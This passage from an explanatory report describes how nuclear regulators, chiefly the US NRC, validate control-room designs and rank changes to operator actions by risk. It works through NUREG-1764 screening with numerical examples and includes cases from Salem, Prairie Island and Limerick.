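0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81 percent.

The true rate could be higher, because colleagues catch slips, or much lower, because one operator now has to use all four at once. The four separate results are not enough to tell which.

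In its reply, NEA keeps the test of the whole control room, so no one has to calculate the final result from the components. It also drops the first draft's proposal to pool raw data across stages. The outside experts doubted that anyone could do this soundly, and the task group changed the text so that testers combine conclusions instead.

Finnish researchers developed one method for doing that, called the Systems Usability Case. Before testing begins, the team breaks the overall goal into smaller ones and gives each a criterion. One of the researchers' goals is that operators can bring the plant to a safe state if they cannot use the main control room. The criterion is a core outlet temperature below 140°C, which the team could test by simulating a control-room fire. Each result then counts for or against a goal. The team has to write out why the evidence supports the conclusion, including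 any assumptions, and must keep failed tests on record even after fixing the fault.

A regulator can follow the reasoning in such a case and challenge a specific step, which is an advantage over a set of test reports. But the method can't make up for a goal that nobody thought of. If the designers never imagined that a stuck sensor could keep the alarm silent, that failure will be missing from the list of goals and from every later test.

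Few companies could afford to keep a qualified test team entirely separate from the designers through years of small tests, and NEA accepts mixed teams in the early stages. Its principle is that a test should be as strict as the later use of its result requires. An owner might run an informal trial to improve a screen and later cite it as a reason to leave that screen out of the final test. By NEA's principle, the trial would then need something like the controls of a final test, which can't be added afterward. Owners therefore have to decide in advance which early results they will want to rely on.

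### Idaho's evaluations of control-room upgrades

In the United States, much of the work on early evaluation comes from Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory helps utilities replace old panels and has a simulator that can reproduce different plants' control rooms on touchscreens. *Early-stage design and evaluation for nuclear power plant control room upgrades* proposes a framework for evaluating these upgrades early in their design. The laboratory's later framework, GONUKE, ties evaluations to the phases of NUREG-0711 and goes beyond its requirements. GONUKE calls for different methods depending on whether the aim is to improve a design or to judge a finished one.

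Control-room validation usually means one late evaluation of the final design, whereas software designers normally test prototypes repeatedly. *Measurement sufficiency versus completeness* makes the more ambitious claim that these repeated early evaluations can form the basis of a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe), and that a regulator could use it to accept the new interface.

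Public accounts of the laboratory's evaluations describe methods more fully than results, but the Limerick trial shows some of what one stage can contribute. The crew met its time limits while simulator staff imitated part of the automation by hand. That result can still hold if the design changes, because the finished system should be faster. The trial's findings about supervising the automation cannot carry over in the same way, and one crew is weak evidence about the plant's other crews.

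The NRC approved the Limerick upgrade before the final crew test, so it had to rely partly on evidence from earlier stages. No US rule describes how much weight such evidence should get.

### What the international standards ask for

International standards called for testing in stages long before the practice had a name. *Nuclear power plants* (1995), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission usually known as IEC 61771, covers verification and validation of the main control room, both for new plants and for changes to existing ones. It calls for the evaluation team to validate the division of work between people and machines once the designers have settled it, and then to validate the complete control room after the detailed design. For the sump switchover, the team would therefore have to show that automating the job is workable before anyone designs the screens. Under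 NUREG-0711, reviewers check the analysis of the division of work on paper, and crews test that division only as part of the finished control room.

IEC adds that the team can repeat the work throughout the design, starting very early, so that it can make changes sooner. One commercial reason is that checking the specifications before manufacturing begins avoids delays on site.

Each step must include preparation, evaluation and resolution of the team's findings. The detailed methods are only suggestions, and a company may use others if it documents them. The evaluation team must combine several disciplines, and it is not responsible for redesigning the control room. The standard's definition of human error excludes mistakes that result from inadequate information or controls, so a crew's failure to notice a badly presented alarm would be attributed to the design, not counted as human error.

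The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Human Factors Engineering in the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (SSG-51) is broader, covering human factors engineering throughout a plant's life, with validation as one part. It recommends ways to meet the agency's requirements for design, commissioning and operation, and safety assessment. The design requirements call for checks of human-factors features at appropriate stages, including with simulators. SSG-51 therefore helps a regulator ask whether a company has a sound program, while IEC 61771 gives more detail on how an evaluation team should do its work.

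| Document | Main subject | When validation takes place |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61771 | Verification and validation of the control room | After the division of work is settled, again for the complete control room, and earlier if useful |
| SSG-51 | Human factors engineering over the plant's life | As part of a wider program |
| IEEE 2411 | Validation of components, subsystems and whole systems | Before the equipment enters service, in one stage or several |

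None of these documents binds a plant owner by itself. IAEA guides take effect when a national regulator builds them into its own rules or uses them to judge an application. IEC standards are formally recommendations, though the IEC's national committees undertake to adopt them as far as possible and to point out any differences. Some regulators have written similar guidance of their own. NEA lists a 1999 report from Sweden's then regulator, along with IEC 61771, among the documents that recommend validation at several points in a design. In Finland, the regulator drew on the Olkiluoto 3 crew tests, and researchers have validated the control-room changes at the Loviisa plant step by step.

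International standards do not ensure that test results from one country apply in another. NRC's *Co-Logo Technical Considerations and Options for IEEE 1023 Update*, a discussion paper from late 2025, gives the example of a control room designed and validated in a country with demanding operator training, then built in a country with different training. Crews in the second country may lack skills that the original validation assumed. Language, units, abbreviations and body size differ too. A vendor that sells one design in several countries therefore faces a problem like that of combining results from staged tests, except that the operators change between tests instead of the screens.

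No regulator appears to have endorsed IEEE 2411. The same paper describes NUREG-0711 as the NRC's traditionally preferred standard for large water-cooled reactors, and names IEEE 1023 and IEC 63351 as more flexible alternatives. IEEE 1023 is the top-level document in IEEE's hierarchy. IEC 63351 (*Nuclear facilities*, 2024) is a newer international standard that covers the whole human-factors program for control rooms. The paper does not mention IEEE 2411, but this proves little, since the paper is about whole programs and IEEE 2411 covers only validation. IEEE and the IEC are discussing a joint standard but have not decided whether to write a new one or adopt an existing one. For now, an applicant in the United States can plan its tests with IEEE 2411, but NRC reviewers will normally compare the plan with NUREG-0711.

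## How changes to human actions are ranked by risk

A long program of crew tests suits a project as large as Limerick's, but most changes at a running plant are smaller, such as a new pump, a revised procedure, or having an operator open a broken automatic valve by hand until the next outage. Some of these changes matter a great deal to safety and others hardly at all. NRC staff use the *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764), last revised in September 2007, to tell them apart. Reviewers first estimate how much safety depends on the affected actions, and this estimate determines whether they carry out a detailed (Level I), moderate (Level II) or minimal (Level III) human-factors review.

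A change can affect people's work in three ways, which the sump switchover can illustrate.

| Effect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New action | People do something they did not do before | The automatic switchover breaks, and the crew has to move the valves by hand |
| Modified action | People do the same job in a different way | The crew moves the valves from a touchscreen instead of a panel |
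| Modified task demand | The steps stay the same, but the conditions change | Larger pumps empty the tank in 15 minutes instead of 20 |

A modified task demand is the easiest change to overlook because the control room looks the same. For example, the crew may have less time for many emergency actions after an owner raises a reactor's power output. Some owners have submitted changes without listing all the human actions they affect. The NRC therefore wants reviewers with experience in operations and risk analysis to look for missing actions, including jobs not usually labeled as human actions in risk models, such as restoring power after the plant loses its grid connection.

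### When an owner needs approval first

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations determines which changes the staff see in advance. The current text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers changes to the plant and procedures described in the final safety analysis report, which sets out the plant's design and the accident analyses that support its license. The procedures include "assumed operator actions and response times", so the section applies when an owner gives a credited action to someone else or allows less time for it, even if no equipment changes.

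The owner must obtain a license amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, which are the operating limits in the license, or meets any of eight criteria. Four of these cover changes that cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those already analyzed. The last two protect the design limits for the barriers around the fuel and the calculation methods behind the safety analysis.

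Owners apply these criteria to their own changes. If an owner decides a change does not need an amendment, it writes down the reasons and sends the NRC a brief summary, which can arrive up to two years later.

Until 1999, the regulation required plant owners to determine whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question". The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that more owners were getting this wrong when they replaced automatic equipment with operators or altered response times. One of its cases led to the enforcement action described earlier. In November 1995, a test at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota showed that an emergency intake line supplied the cooling pumps with less river water than the safety analysis assumed they would get after an earthquake. The owner decided that operators would shut off the less important users of that water. To give them time, it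 also assumed that the ordinary intake canal, which did not meet earthquake standards, would stay usable for at least an hour. The NRC concluded that the owner should have asked for approval, because nobody had evaluated the canal or the operator actions for this purpose.

The NRC had approved a partly automatic sump switchover at Salem Unit 2 that left more than ten steps to the crew. In March 1996 the owner rewrote the emergency procedures, which gave operators less time and, in some cases, interrupted the flow of water to the core. For a small pipe break, the new design assumed that they had 11.3 minutes. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could finish in time in the worst case, when a valve between the storage tank and the pumps fails to close. Salem's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the trials had left out the extra steps it requires. The owner had also made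 no allowance for plausible mistakes.

In a third case, by contrast, the NRC decided that a change did not need approval, although it altered the safety analysis report. Another owner had added steps for starting a system that takes samples after an accident. The NRC's reason was that an operator who got the steps wrong would hardly affect the accident and could take samples by other means.

Owners of some new reactors can now use a different test. Like Section 50.59, it determines whether an owner needs approval before making a change. The method, NEI 22-05, is set out in *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry association. The NRC endorses it, with some clarifications, in *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), the notice that issued Regulatory Guide 1.261. The NRC's list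 of regulatory guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, dates the guide to June 2026. The method is only for reactors whose owners used certain industry methods for designs not cooled by ordinary water.

Those owners base much more of their licensing case on a probabilistic risk assessment than the owners of older plants did. The NRC therefore thinks the Section 50.59 criteria, which it wrote for the older kind of case, may not fit them well. The new method is voluntary, and an owner who wants to use it has to request an exemption from Section 50.59 and propose accompanying license conditions. The guide changes nothing for the water-cooled plants now running, which still need to apply the eight criteria.

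### The risk of the whole change

The NRC staff screen a submitted change in four steps. They first place the whole change, including both equipment and human actions, in one of three regions. Analysts calculate the core damage frequency with the change in place and subtract the current frequency. They do the same for the large early release frequency, the estimated frequency of accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

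The regions come from the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, its general guide to risk-based decisions. An increase in core damage frequency of less than one per million reactor-years is in Region III, the least serious. An increase of more than ten per million is in Region I. Increases between these limits are in Region II, unless the plant's total core damage frequency is already above 100 per million, in which case they are also in Region I. The limits for large early releases are one-tenth as high.

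In the first section's example, new screens put the manual start of the backup pumps three pages deep, and the core damage frequency rose from 11 to 15 per million reactor-years. The increase is

15 − 11 = 4 per million,

which is in Region II.

The NRC will probably reject a change in Region I, but it can accept one that has benefits the risk model leaves out or that comes with measures to offset the risk. If a Region I change affects only human actions and the staff do not reject it, it goes straight to a Level I review. Reviewers generally do not want human actions to be this important to risk, but some are, and the NRC gives the manual sump switchover as an example. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency was already considering in 1978 whether operators should have such jobs at all.

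A change in Region II or III continues to the second step, no matter how small the calculated increase in risk. One reason is that better equipment can hide a riskier human action. If a new pump lowers the core damage frequency by five per million and a harder manual task raises it by four, the change as a whole looks like an improvement.

The other reason is that the first step takes the owner's estimate of human error at face value. Suppose a plant needs a certain valve to open once in a thousand years, and core damage follows if it stays shut. The valve opens automatically and fails once in a thousand demands, so it contributes

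0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one per million reactor-years. The owner now wants an operator to open it instead, and assumes that the operator will also fail once in a thousand demands. The calculated increase is zero. But if the operator actually fails one time in 20, the contribution is 50 per million. The first step would miss this because the comparison depends on a number for which the owner may have little evidence.

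### How much depends on one action

The second step therefore examines the human action by itself, using two importance measures. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from accident sequences in which the action fails:

Fussell-Vesely = frequency of sequences that include the failed action ÷ core damage frequency.

Risk Achievement Worth is the factor by which the core damage frequency would rise if the action always failed:

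Risk Achievement Worth = core damage frequency if the action always fails ÷ core damage frequency.

Analysts use the core damage frequency with the change in place for both. Suppose that it is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 20 per million reactor-years, that the human error probability is 0.01, and that the sequences that include the failed action add up to 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.6 per million. Then

Fussell-Vesely = 0.6 ÷ 20 = 0.03,

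so the action's failure plays a part in 3 percent of the risk.

For Risk Achievement Worth, the error probability goes from 0.01 to 1. The sequences become a hundred times more frequent, 60 per million instead of 0.6, while the rest of the risk stays at 19.4. The total is 79.4, and

Risk Achievement Worth = 79.4 ÷ 20 = about 4.

NRC staff plot each measure against the core damage frequency on a chart divided into Levels I, II and III. On the chart for Risk Achievement Worth, the line between Levels I and II corresponds to roughly 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, and the line between Levels II and III to roughly 10. The action in the example, at about 80, is near the top of Level II. If the two charts give different levels, the higher-risk level applies.

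The two measures respond very differently to the error probability, as the next table shows for the same plant. Frequencies are per million reactor-years.

| Error probability | Core damage frequency | Fussell-Vesely | Risk Achievement Worth | Core damage frequency if the action always fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.5 | 0.003 | 4.1 | 79.4 |
| 0.01 | 20.0 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 79.4 |
| 0.1 | 25.4 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 79.4 |
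| 1 | 79.4 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 79.4 |

If the owner argues that its operators are ten times more reliable than first estimated, Fussell-Vesely falls to a tenth of its value, but Risk Achievement Worth barely changes and the last column does not change. An owner therefore can't avoid a detailed review by claiming that its operators almost never fail, which is a claim the review is meant to check.

The bottom row shows why Risk Achievement Worth is not enough by itself. Owners sometimes set an action's error probability to 1 in their risk model, giving the action no credit even though the emergency procedures call for it. Risk Achievement Worth is then exactly 1, the value for an action that makes no difference, because the model already assumes failure. The Fussell-Vesely value shows that failures of the action are involved in three quarters of the risk. The NRC tells reviewers not to give such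 an action the lowest level automatically.

A mistake in the error probability therefore pushes the two measures in opposite directions, which is why the NRC considers this step fairly robust. Analysts can also recalculate the measures across the plausible range of error probabilities and keep the cautious result. But the measures also depend on the rest of the risk model. If it understates how often the plant will need the action, both measures will be too low.

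It also matters which failures analysts group together. In the first section's example, the crew has to start the backup pumps by hand 100 times per million reactor-years. Suppose that this time it has two ways to do so. An operator can start the pumps from the control room, and if that fails, a colleague can start them by hand at the pumps, each with an error probability of 0.01. Always failing at one of them would produce only

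100 × 0.01 = 1

accident per million reactor-years, which looks minor. Always failing at both would produce 100. If the crew wrongly believes that the pumps are running, nobody will try either method, so treating the two actions separately gives a misleading answer. The NRC tells analysts to combine actions that depend on each other in this way, and warns that such dependence becomes more likely when a change affects more than about five actions.

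Without the local start, the pump action on the new screens is almost exactly on the line between Levels I and II. If it always failed, the core damage frequency would be 110 per million, including 10 from all the other chains. The present frequency is 15 per million, so the Risk Achievement Worth is about 7. When an action is this close to a line, the NRC lets reviewers use the third step to decide its level.

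Neither measure reflects a harmful action that the risk model leaves out. The operators at Three Mile Island took a harmful action when they cut back working pumps. Risk models usually include few such actions because so many are possible. An on-screen button that makes it easier to stop the wrong pump could therefore leave every importance measure unchanged.

### Questions the numbers leave out

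In the third step, reviewers answer 12 questions about how the change affects the people who do the work. They check whether the action has caused trouble before, at this plant or similar ones, and whether the change adds actions or gives people a job that automation used to do. They also check whether the change makes the work much more complex or hurried, or requires it in circumstances that nobody had considered. Other questions cover whether the displays and controls, the procedures or the training change significantly. The last four are about working conditions, such as one operator now doing what two used to do, a less qualified person taking over, more need for communication, or more noise or radiation.

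Reviewers have to judge whether a change gives operators a significant new responsibility. If an operator must now open a valve that used to open automatically, and the job is much like others that operators do routinely, the NRC does not count this change on its own. Several such valves in the same emergency might count, because the extra work adds up.

If many answers are yes, the review should probably go up one level. If only one or two answers are yes, reviewers decide whether the reason is serious enough to raise it. If most answers are no and the action is clear, easy and well supported, the review can go down one level. It can also go down when the only effect of the change is to give operators more time, because the high importance measures then reflect an action that the change has made easier.

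Before moving an action down to Level III, reviewers must also check that it has no part in a safety function, that its failure could not start an accident, that it does not help contain radioactive material in a severe accident, and that a mistake in it could not release any. Few emergency actions could meet the first condition, so an important action that starts at Level II will seldom drop to Level III.

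In the fourth step, reviewers combine the results.

| Level from the importance measures | Questions lower it | Questions leave it unchanged | Questions raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | Level II | Level I | Level I |
| Level II | Level III | Level II | Level I |
| Level III | Level III | Level III | Level II |

The recommended levels are the same whether the whole change is in Region I, II or III, except for Region I changes that affect only human actions. The region mainly determines whether the NRC will consider the change, while the importance measures and the questions determine how closely it looks at the operators' part.

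Reviewers can depart from the table. In most boiling-water reactors, for example, operators have to start a system that cools the suppression pool, the large body of water that absorbs steam in an accident. This action ranks very high in the risk model. If an owner makes the equipment more reliable, the change as a whole lowers risk and falls in Region III, but the operator action is still assigned to Level I. It would then get a detailed review even though the operators' job may not have changed. The NRC allows a Level II review instead if the action is simple and unhurried and has good procedures, training and controls.

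The displays and controls for starting the pump have changed significantly, and the operator now has to search for a page on the new screens. Because the risk measures already fall on the boundary between review levels, these changes suggest a Level I review.

The NRC decided to review low-risk actions more closely than it first proposed. Its *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions*, written by researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory and published in October 2000, would have given these actions no human-factors review. Under the 2007 guidance, the staff still usually check only that the action belongs in Level III and that the plant still meets the regulations. But if the questions raise a particular concern, such as a confusing new procedure, the staff can review that point alone.

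### Temporary changes

Owners often ask for changes that will last only days or weeks, typically so an operator can do the job of broken automatic equipment until they fix it. In the 1997 notice, the NRC quoted its earlier guidance that such an arrangement should normally last only until the owner can promptly repair the equipment.

A small extra risk for a week is less serious than the same risk for 20 years, so the first screening step includes time. Analysts multiply the increase in core damage frequency by the duration:

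added probability of core damage = increase per year × fraction of a year.

A temporary change falls in Region III if the added probability is less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ (0.5 in a million), and in Region I if it is more than 5 × 10⁻⁶ (5 in a million). The NRC adapted these limits from its guidance on how long equipment may be out of service. It treats any change that will last a year or more as permanent.

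Suppose that the new screens with the buried pump control are only a stopgap, and add 4 per million a year while they are in use. After 30 days, the added probability is

4 × 30/365 = 0.33 in a million,

and after 60 days it is 0.66. The change crosses into Region II after about 46 days. The table compares this with a much larger increase.

| Increase per million reactor-years | Duration | Added probability, in a million | Region |
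|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 days | 0.33 | III |
| 4 | 60 days | 0.66 | II |
| 100 | 1 day | 0.27 | III |
| 100 | 7 days | 1.9 | II |

A permanent increase of 100 per million in core damage frequency would be far into Region I. At a plant where the frequency is normally 11 per million, that increase makes core damage about ten times as likely. Yet an owner could run the plant in that condition for a day and still be in the least serious region. The NRC admits that a strict reading of the method "would allow acceptance of potentially large increases in risk" if they are brief.

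One argument for accepting this is that, if the estimates are right, one day at the higher risk adds less to the chance of an accident than two months at the lower one. Shutting a reactor down to avoid the higher-risk day also has risks, because the crew must carry out many steps and depend on systems that are normally idle.

The weak point is the assumption that the estimates are right. A tenfold jump in risk usually means the plant has lost a whole layer of protection and is relying on one that remains. If that layer is an operator doing an unfamiliar job with a temporary procedure, the error probability is especially uncertain. If the estimate is five times too low, the one-day change in the table could add as much as 1.4 in a million and would belong in Region II.

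The NRC asks reviewers to consider two further problems. First, other equipment may be out of service during the change, and the combined risk can be much greater than the sum of the two risks, so the staff may restrict what else the owner can take out of service. Second, an owner may make several requests, so someone has to keep a running total. Two one-day changes of the kind in the table would each pass as Region III, but together they add 0.55 in a million to the risk, which is above the Region III limit.

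After the first step, a temporary change goes through the same importance measures and questions as a permanent one. Risk Achievement Worth does not account for duration, so an action the plant needs for only a week can still get a Level I review.

### When the owner submits no risk estimates

Many requests rest on a traditional safety analysis and contain no risk figures. The NRC first considers whether that is acceptable. Staff should consult a risk analyst if, for example, the change significantly alters what operators must do or how much time they have to recover a function. In special circumstances, such as when a change meets the regulations but may still pose an undue risk, staff can ask the owner for risk information or reject the request.

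If the request goes ahead without such information, reviewers can estimate the action's importance in two ways. In one, an NRC risk analyst works out which safety functions would be impaired if the action failed, what equipment would remain, and how often the plant would need the action. The NRC's simplified models of each plant help with this. The result is a rough Risk Achievement Worth, which the analyst places on the same chart.

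When no risk analyst is available, a human-factors reviewer compares the action with lists of generic actions that earlier studies found important. Boiling-water reactors and pressurized-water reactors have separate lists.

| Where the action appears | Examples for a pressurized-water reactor | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, important | Switching the pumps to the sump; feed and bleed; stopping the coolant pumps when their seals lose cooling | Level I |
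| Group 2, potentially important | Restoring electrical power; isolating a leaking steam generator; closing the block valve behind a stuck-open relief valve | Level I or II |
| Neither, but part of a system of high importance | Depends on the plant | Level I or II |
| Neither, and part of a system of moderate importance | Depends on the plant | Level II |
| Neither, and part of a system of low importance | Depends on the plant | Level III |

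The last example in Group 2 is the action that would have stopped the leak at Three Mile Island. It is classed as only "potentially" important because the grouping reflects averages across many plants, and reviewers can still start its review at Level I.

Reviewers then ask the same 12 questions. They rely more on the answers than they would with a full risk calculation, because the starting level is less certain. For the same reason, they may keep an action at its starting level even when the answers suggest lowering it.

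The generic lists are intentionally cautious, but the NRC warns that they may not always be cautious enough. The staff last updated them with risk models from 2001 and 2002, and an action may matter more at one plant than at most others. New actions are the hardest to rank. The NRC says that an action no one has modeled could be highly important even if its system ranks low. Yet when a risk analyst makes the estimate, the guidance treats an action missing from all the models as generally unimportant and lets the analyst start it at Level III. This makes sense for an old action that analysts have had years to consider, but it is a poor guide for one that a new digital system has just created, so the questions in the third step matter most for new actions.

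The guidance is outdated for digital control rooms in other ways too. Until the NRC finishes its update, reviewers are using a 2007 method whose questions about displays mostly concern a change from a panel to a computer terminal.

### Changes that may no longer reach the reviewers

This screening happens only if an owner asks for approval, and the NRC's July 2026 proposal would change when owners have to ask. As the first section described, owners could use risk results to answer two of the eight criteria, those on accident frequency and the likelihood of malfunctions. The NRC would require a risk model that fully covers the change and that it has already accepted for some other use. The public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

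The NRC argues that risk models have matured since 1999, when it declined to allow them for this purpose. A change that adds a very small, calculable amount of risk could reasonably count as minor, and calculating the risk would make owners' decisions more consistent than engineering judgment does. This argument is strong for a replacement pump with a long service record.

It is weaker for human actions. The NRC expects owners to use the core damage frequency, the large early release frequency, and the changes in them, which is essentially the first of the four screening steps. In the valve example, this step would show no increase in risk when an operator replaced the automation, because the owner assumed that the operator was just as reliable. The staff added the importance measures and the questions partly to catch such cases, but would apply them only after the owner had asked for approval.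 An owner could calculate Risk Achievement Worth from the same model with little extra work, and a high value would be a sensible reason to send the change to the NRC whatever the calculated increase.

The proposal would leave the other six criteria in place, and some of these changes may still meet one of them. An operator can make mistakes that an automatic valve cannot, such as opening the wrong valve. At Prairie Island, the NRC objected to the new operator actions partly because mistakes in them could have caused a malfunction that nobody had evaluated. An owner who took the criterion on unevaluated malfunctions seriously would often have to ask for approval even when the risk model showed no increase in risk.

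## What the regulator checks before accepting a changed action

After ranking a changed action, NRC staff use the later chapters of NUREG-1764 to check whether people can carry it out reliably. In August 2026 the NRC still listed the 2007 revision as the newest. In the running example, the owner moved the manual start of the backup pumps onto new screens, three pages deep, and the ranking pointed to a detailed Level I review. Actions that affect risk less get a moderate Level II review or a minimal Level III review.

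### The three levels of review

Level I has counterparts to 10 of the 12 elements in NUREG-0711, all except program management and the comparison of the finished plant with the design. Level II covers similar topics in much less depth and gives owners and reviewers more freedom in how they collect evidence.

| Topic | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations | The plant still meets them or has an exemption | Same | Same |
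| Defense in depth | Full check, including errors that could defeat several safeguards | Shorter check | No separate check |
| Earlier problems | Review of plant records and interviews with staff | Fixes for problems already known | None |
| Tasks | Full analysis of steps, conditions, workload and credible errors | Description of the steps, the cues to start and stop, and credible errors | None |
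| Staffing | Typical and minimum crews, with their other duties | Effect on typical and minimum crews | None |
| Risk model | Update to include the change, or a reason to leave it alone | No separate review | Confirmation that the action belongs in Level III |
| Displays, procedures and training | Review of how the owner designed them | Description of the changes, with reasons if procedures or training stay the same | None |
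| Test | Trials with more than one crew | Walkthrough with at least one crew | None |
| After approval | Monitoring of operators' performance | None | None |

Reviewers can shorten a Level I review where nothing relevant has changed. If the owner uses displays and controls that already serve safety functions at the plant, reviewers do not need to study their operating history. If people and automation divide the work as before, reviewers go straight to the task analysis. The NRC does not allow this for verification and crew tests, which it expects even when no display changes.

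The owner can test actions outside the control room on a mockup, or in a plant drill while the equipment is out of service. Field operators take part in these trials. The owner can leave out managers who hold operating licenses but do not normally run the plant.

In a Level II review, at least one crew walks through the action at the real controls, under realistic conditions and with any complications that could affect the operators. Reviewers look for evidence that the procedure is usable, the training covered the change, and the operators can finish within the time limit for each scenario.

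Suppose one crew in three would fail to find the page with the buried pump-start button in time. A test with one crew would reveal the fault 33 percent of the time, with two crews 56 percent, and with three crews 70 percent. A walkthrough would probably reveal it less often, because operators who know which action is being tested are already looking for the button.

One crew is therefore weak evidence for an action near the top of Level II. The action in the previous section's example would raise the core damage frequency to about 80 per million reactor-years if it always failed, and Level I starts at roughly 100. The NRC lets staff add selected Level I criteria to a Level II review in special circumstances. Near the boundary, adding a second and third crew would be sensible and inexpensive, since operators already come to the simulator regularly for training.

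At Level III, reviewers do little more than confirm the ranking. The NRC encourages owners to apply the Level II criteria but does not expect them to.

### Checks that can overrule a good risk estimate

At Levels I and II, reviewers also make deterministic checks, which do not depend on a calculated probability of an accident. The owner must show that the plant would still meet the regulations and that the change does not compromise defense in depth.

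The review includes a check that the owner does not rely too heavily on what the NRC calls programmatic activities, such as procedures and training, to make up for weaknesses in the design. Suppose a valve tends to drift shut because its motor is too small. Sending an operator to reopen it every hour costs much less than a new motor, and a risk model may show hardly any difference between the two if analysts assume that the operator almost always goes. But the valve is still defective, and the plant depends on operators remembering to reopen it for as long as the procedure is in place.

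Reviewers also look for a new operator error that could defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose a plant has two separate cooling lines, either of which is enough. Each has a valve that opens automatically and fails once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both lines fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. The owner now wants an operator to open both valves by hand, and estimates one error in a hundred for each. Multiplying gives one in 10,000 again, so the calculated risk is the same. But one operator, looking at one gauge, decides whether to open either valve. An operator who misreads the gauge leaves both shut, and the true chance of losing both lines could be close to one in a hundred.

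A careful risk analyst would notice the connection and correct the number, but reviewers check for it either way. The NRC suggests having a second person independently confirm that someone has done an important action properly. This guards well against a skipped valve, but poorly against a misread gauge if the second person reads the same gauge.

In some accidents that the license assumes, safety systems can do their job only if operators take actions that have no automatic equivalent. The NRC tells reviewers to credit such an action only if operators can complete it with instruments consistent with Regulatory Guide 1.97, its guide to monitoring a plant during and after an accident. An owner can justify another approach. Under the guide, the main readings must generally come from redundant instruments that have emergency power and can withstand earthquakes and accident conditions, and operators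 must be able to see those readings continuously.

The regulator may reject an action even if crews perform it perfectly in the simulator, where sensors fail only if the testers make them fail. For example, crews might switch the pumps to the sump on time in every trial, but the action may still not count if steam from the broken pipe could disable the real tank-level sensor.

An owner could fairly object that these checks might block a change with almost no effect on risk. The NRC does allow some flexibility, since defense in depth may change as long as the plant maintains it overall, and the amount of redundancy should suit how often the plant needs the system and how uncertain the estimates are. The checks are therefore less mechanical than the word "deterministic" suggests, and owners and reviewers can disagree about them. The argument for keeping them is that risk models are weakest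 where a change relies on a new human action, because there are no records of people performing it.

### How the NRC weighs the results

The final decision has six main factors:

- the change in core damage frequency
- the change in large early release frequency
- the importance measures for the action
- the time the change will last, if it is temporary
- the human-factors findings
- the deterministic checks

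The NRC calls reviewers' confidence that operators can do the job "a most important consideration", and says that no single analysis is sufficient. The staff have no formula for combining the factors, but they have to document the evidence clearly.

Risk numbers cannot settle the matter alone because they depend partly on the human-factors findings. In the pump example, the owner put the chance of failing to start the pumps from the new screens at five in a hundred. That added four core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, which is in Region II. Suppose that in the Level I trials two crews out of three take far too long to find the page. Reviewers would stop believing the owner's estimate. At 20 failures in a hundred, the chain of failures would contribute

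0.1 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.00002,

or 20 per million. It contributed one per million before the new screens, so the increase is 19 per million. That is in Region I, where the NRC normally refuses a change.

Good human-factors findings can also help an owner. Even for a new action in Region I, the NRC considers how well the owner has designed the work.

When the decision is difficult, staff can consider supplementary factors such as the combined effect of the owner's earlier changes, the added burden on operators, the plant's inspection record, and whether the owner could get the same benefit at less risk. The last factor would count against the buried pump start, because the owner could put the button on the first page.

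The NRC wrote NUREG-1764 partly to make its reviews more consistent. The method has no fixed weights, so two reviewers can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence, but it makes them more likely to look at the same evidence and write down their reasons. A scoring formula would be more predictable, but it would have to put a clumsy procedure and a small increase in core damage frequency on the same scale, and nobody has a good basis for doing that.

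### Salem: less time for the same job

The hurried sump switchover at Salem Unit 2, described in the previous section, came before NUREG-1764, but a Level I review would have found the same gaps that the NRC did. The task analysis has to identify credible errors, which the owner had left out. Trials have to consider the conditions in which the plant needs the action, including the stuck valve that Salem's simulator could not reproduce. The owner would have had to improve the simulator or find another way to test the extra steps.

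### Limerick: operators as the backup for software

Constellation analyzed what operators could do if the software in Limerick's new protection system failed. It assumed that a hidden defect disabled all the protection functions that run on the main software during an accident, and it also considered partial failures and false readings. A separate backup system, built on different technology, would start some equipment automatically, and operators would do the rest by hand.

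Constellation also analyzed ten cases in which the failed software does something unnecessary, such as shutting off a cooling system. All ten required manual actions. Constellation assumed that no accident was happening at the same time, which the NRC found consistent with its guidance.

NRC staff traced the manual actions to the equipment they depend on. The buttons that shut down the reactor have their own wiring and do not depend on the software. Operators can start the emergency systems from either of two other sets of controls. The feedwater pumps and the valves that release steam to the turbine condenser have separate controllers. Constellation designed one display that gathers the readings and controls that would still be reliable after a software failure, so operators would not have to work out which screens were still accurate.

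The commands to the emergency pumps and valves nevertheless pass through one type of electronic module. Each module receives commands from the protection system and from the backup, and selects which to pass on. NRC staff recognized that a defect shared by all the modules would block both automatic and manual commands from the control room, even if operators pressed the right button within seconds.

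Constellation maintained that the modules contained no such defect. It supported this with simulations of their logic in 2015 and a simulation in 2025 that tried every combination of inputs. It described the evidence in a letter of September 26, 2025, and the NRC approved the upgrade just over three months later. The NRC staff also considered what operators know about other plant equipment they could use if the normal controls failed. A crew test could not have shown whether the modules had the defect, because a simulator relays every command unless someone programs it not to.

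### Limerick: the Level I review

Constellation's analysis put the manual actions affected by the new control room in the high-importance category, so NRC staff gave them a Level I review. Constellation applied in September 2022. Before approving the upgrade in January 2026, the NRC received 30 letters supplementing the application and audited the project.

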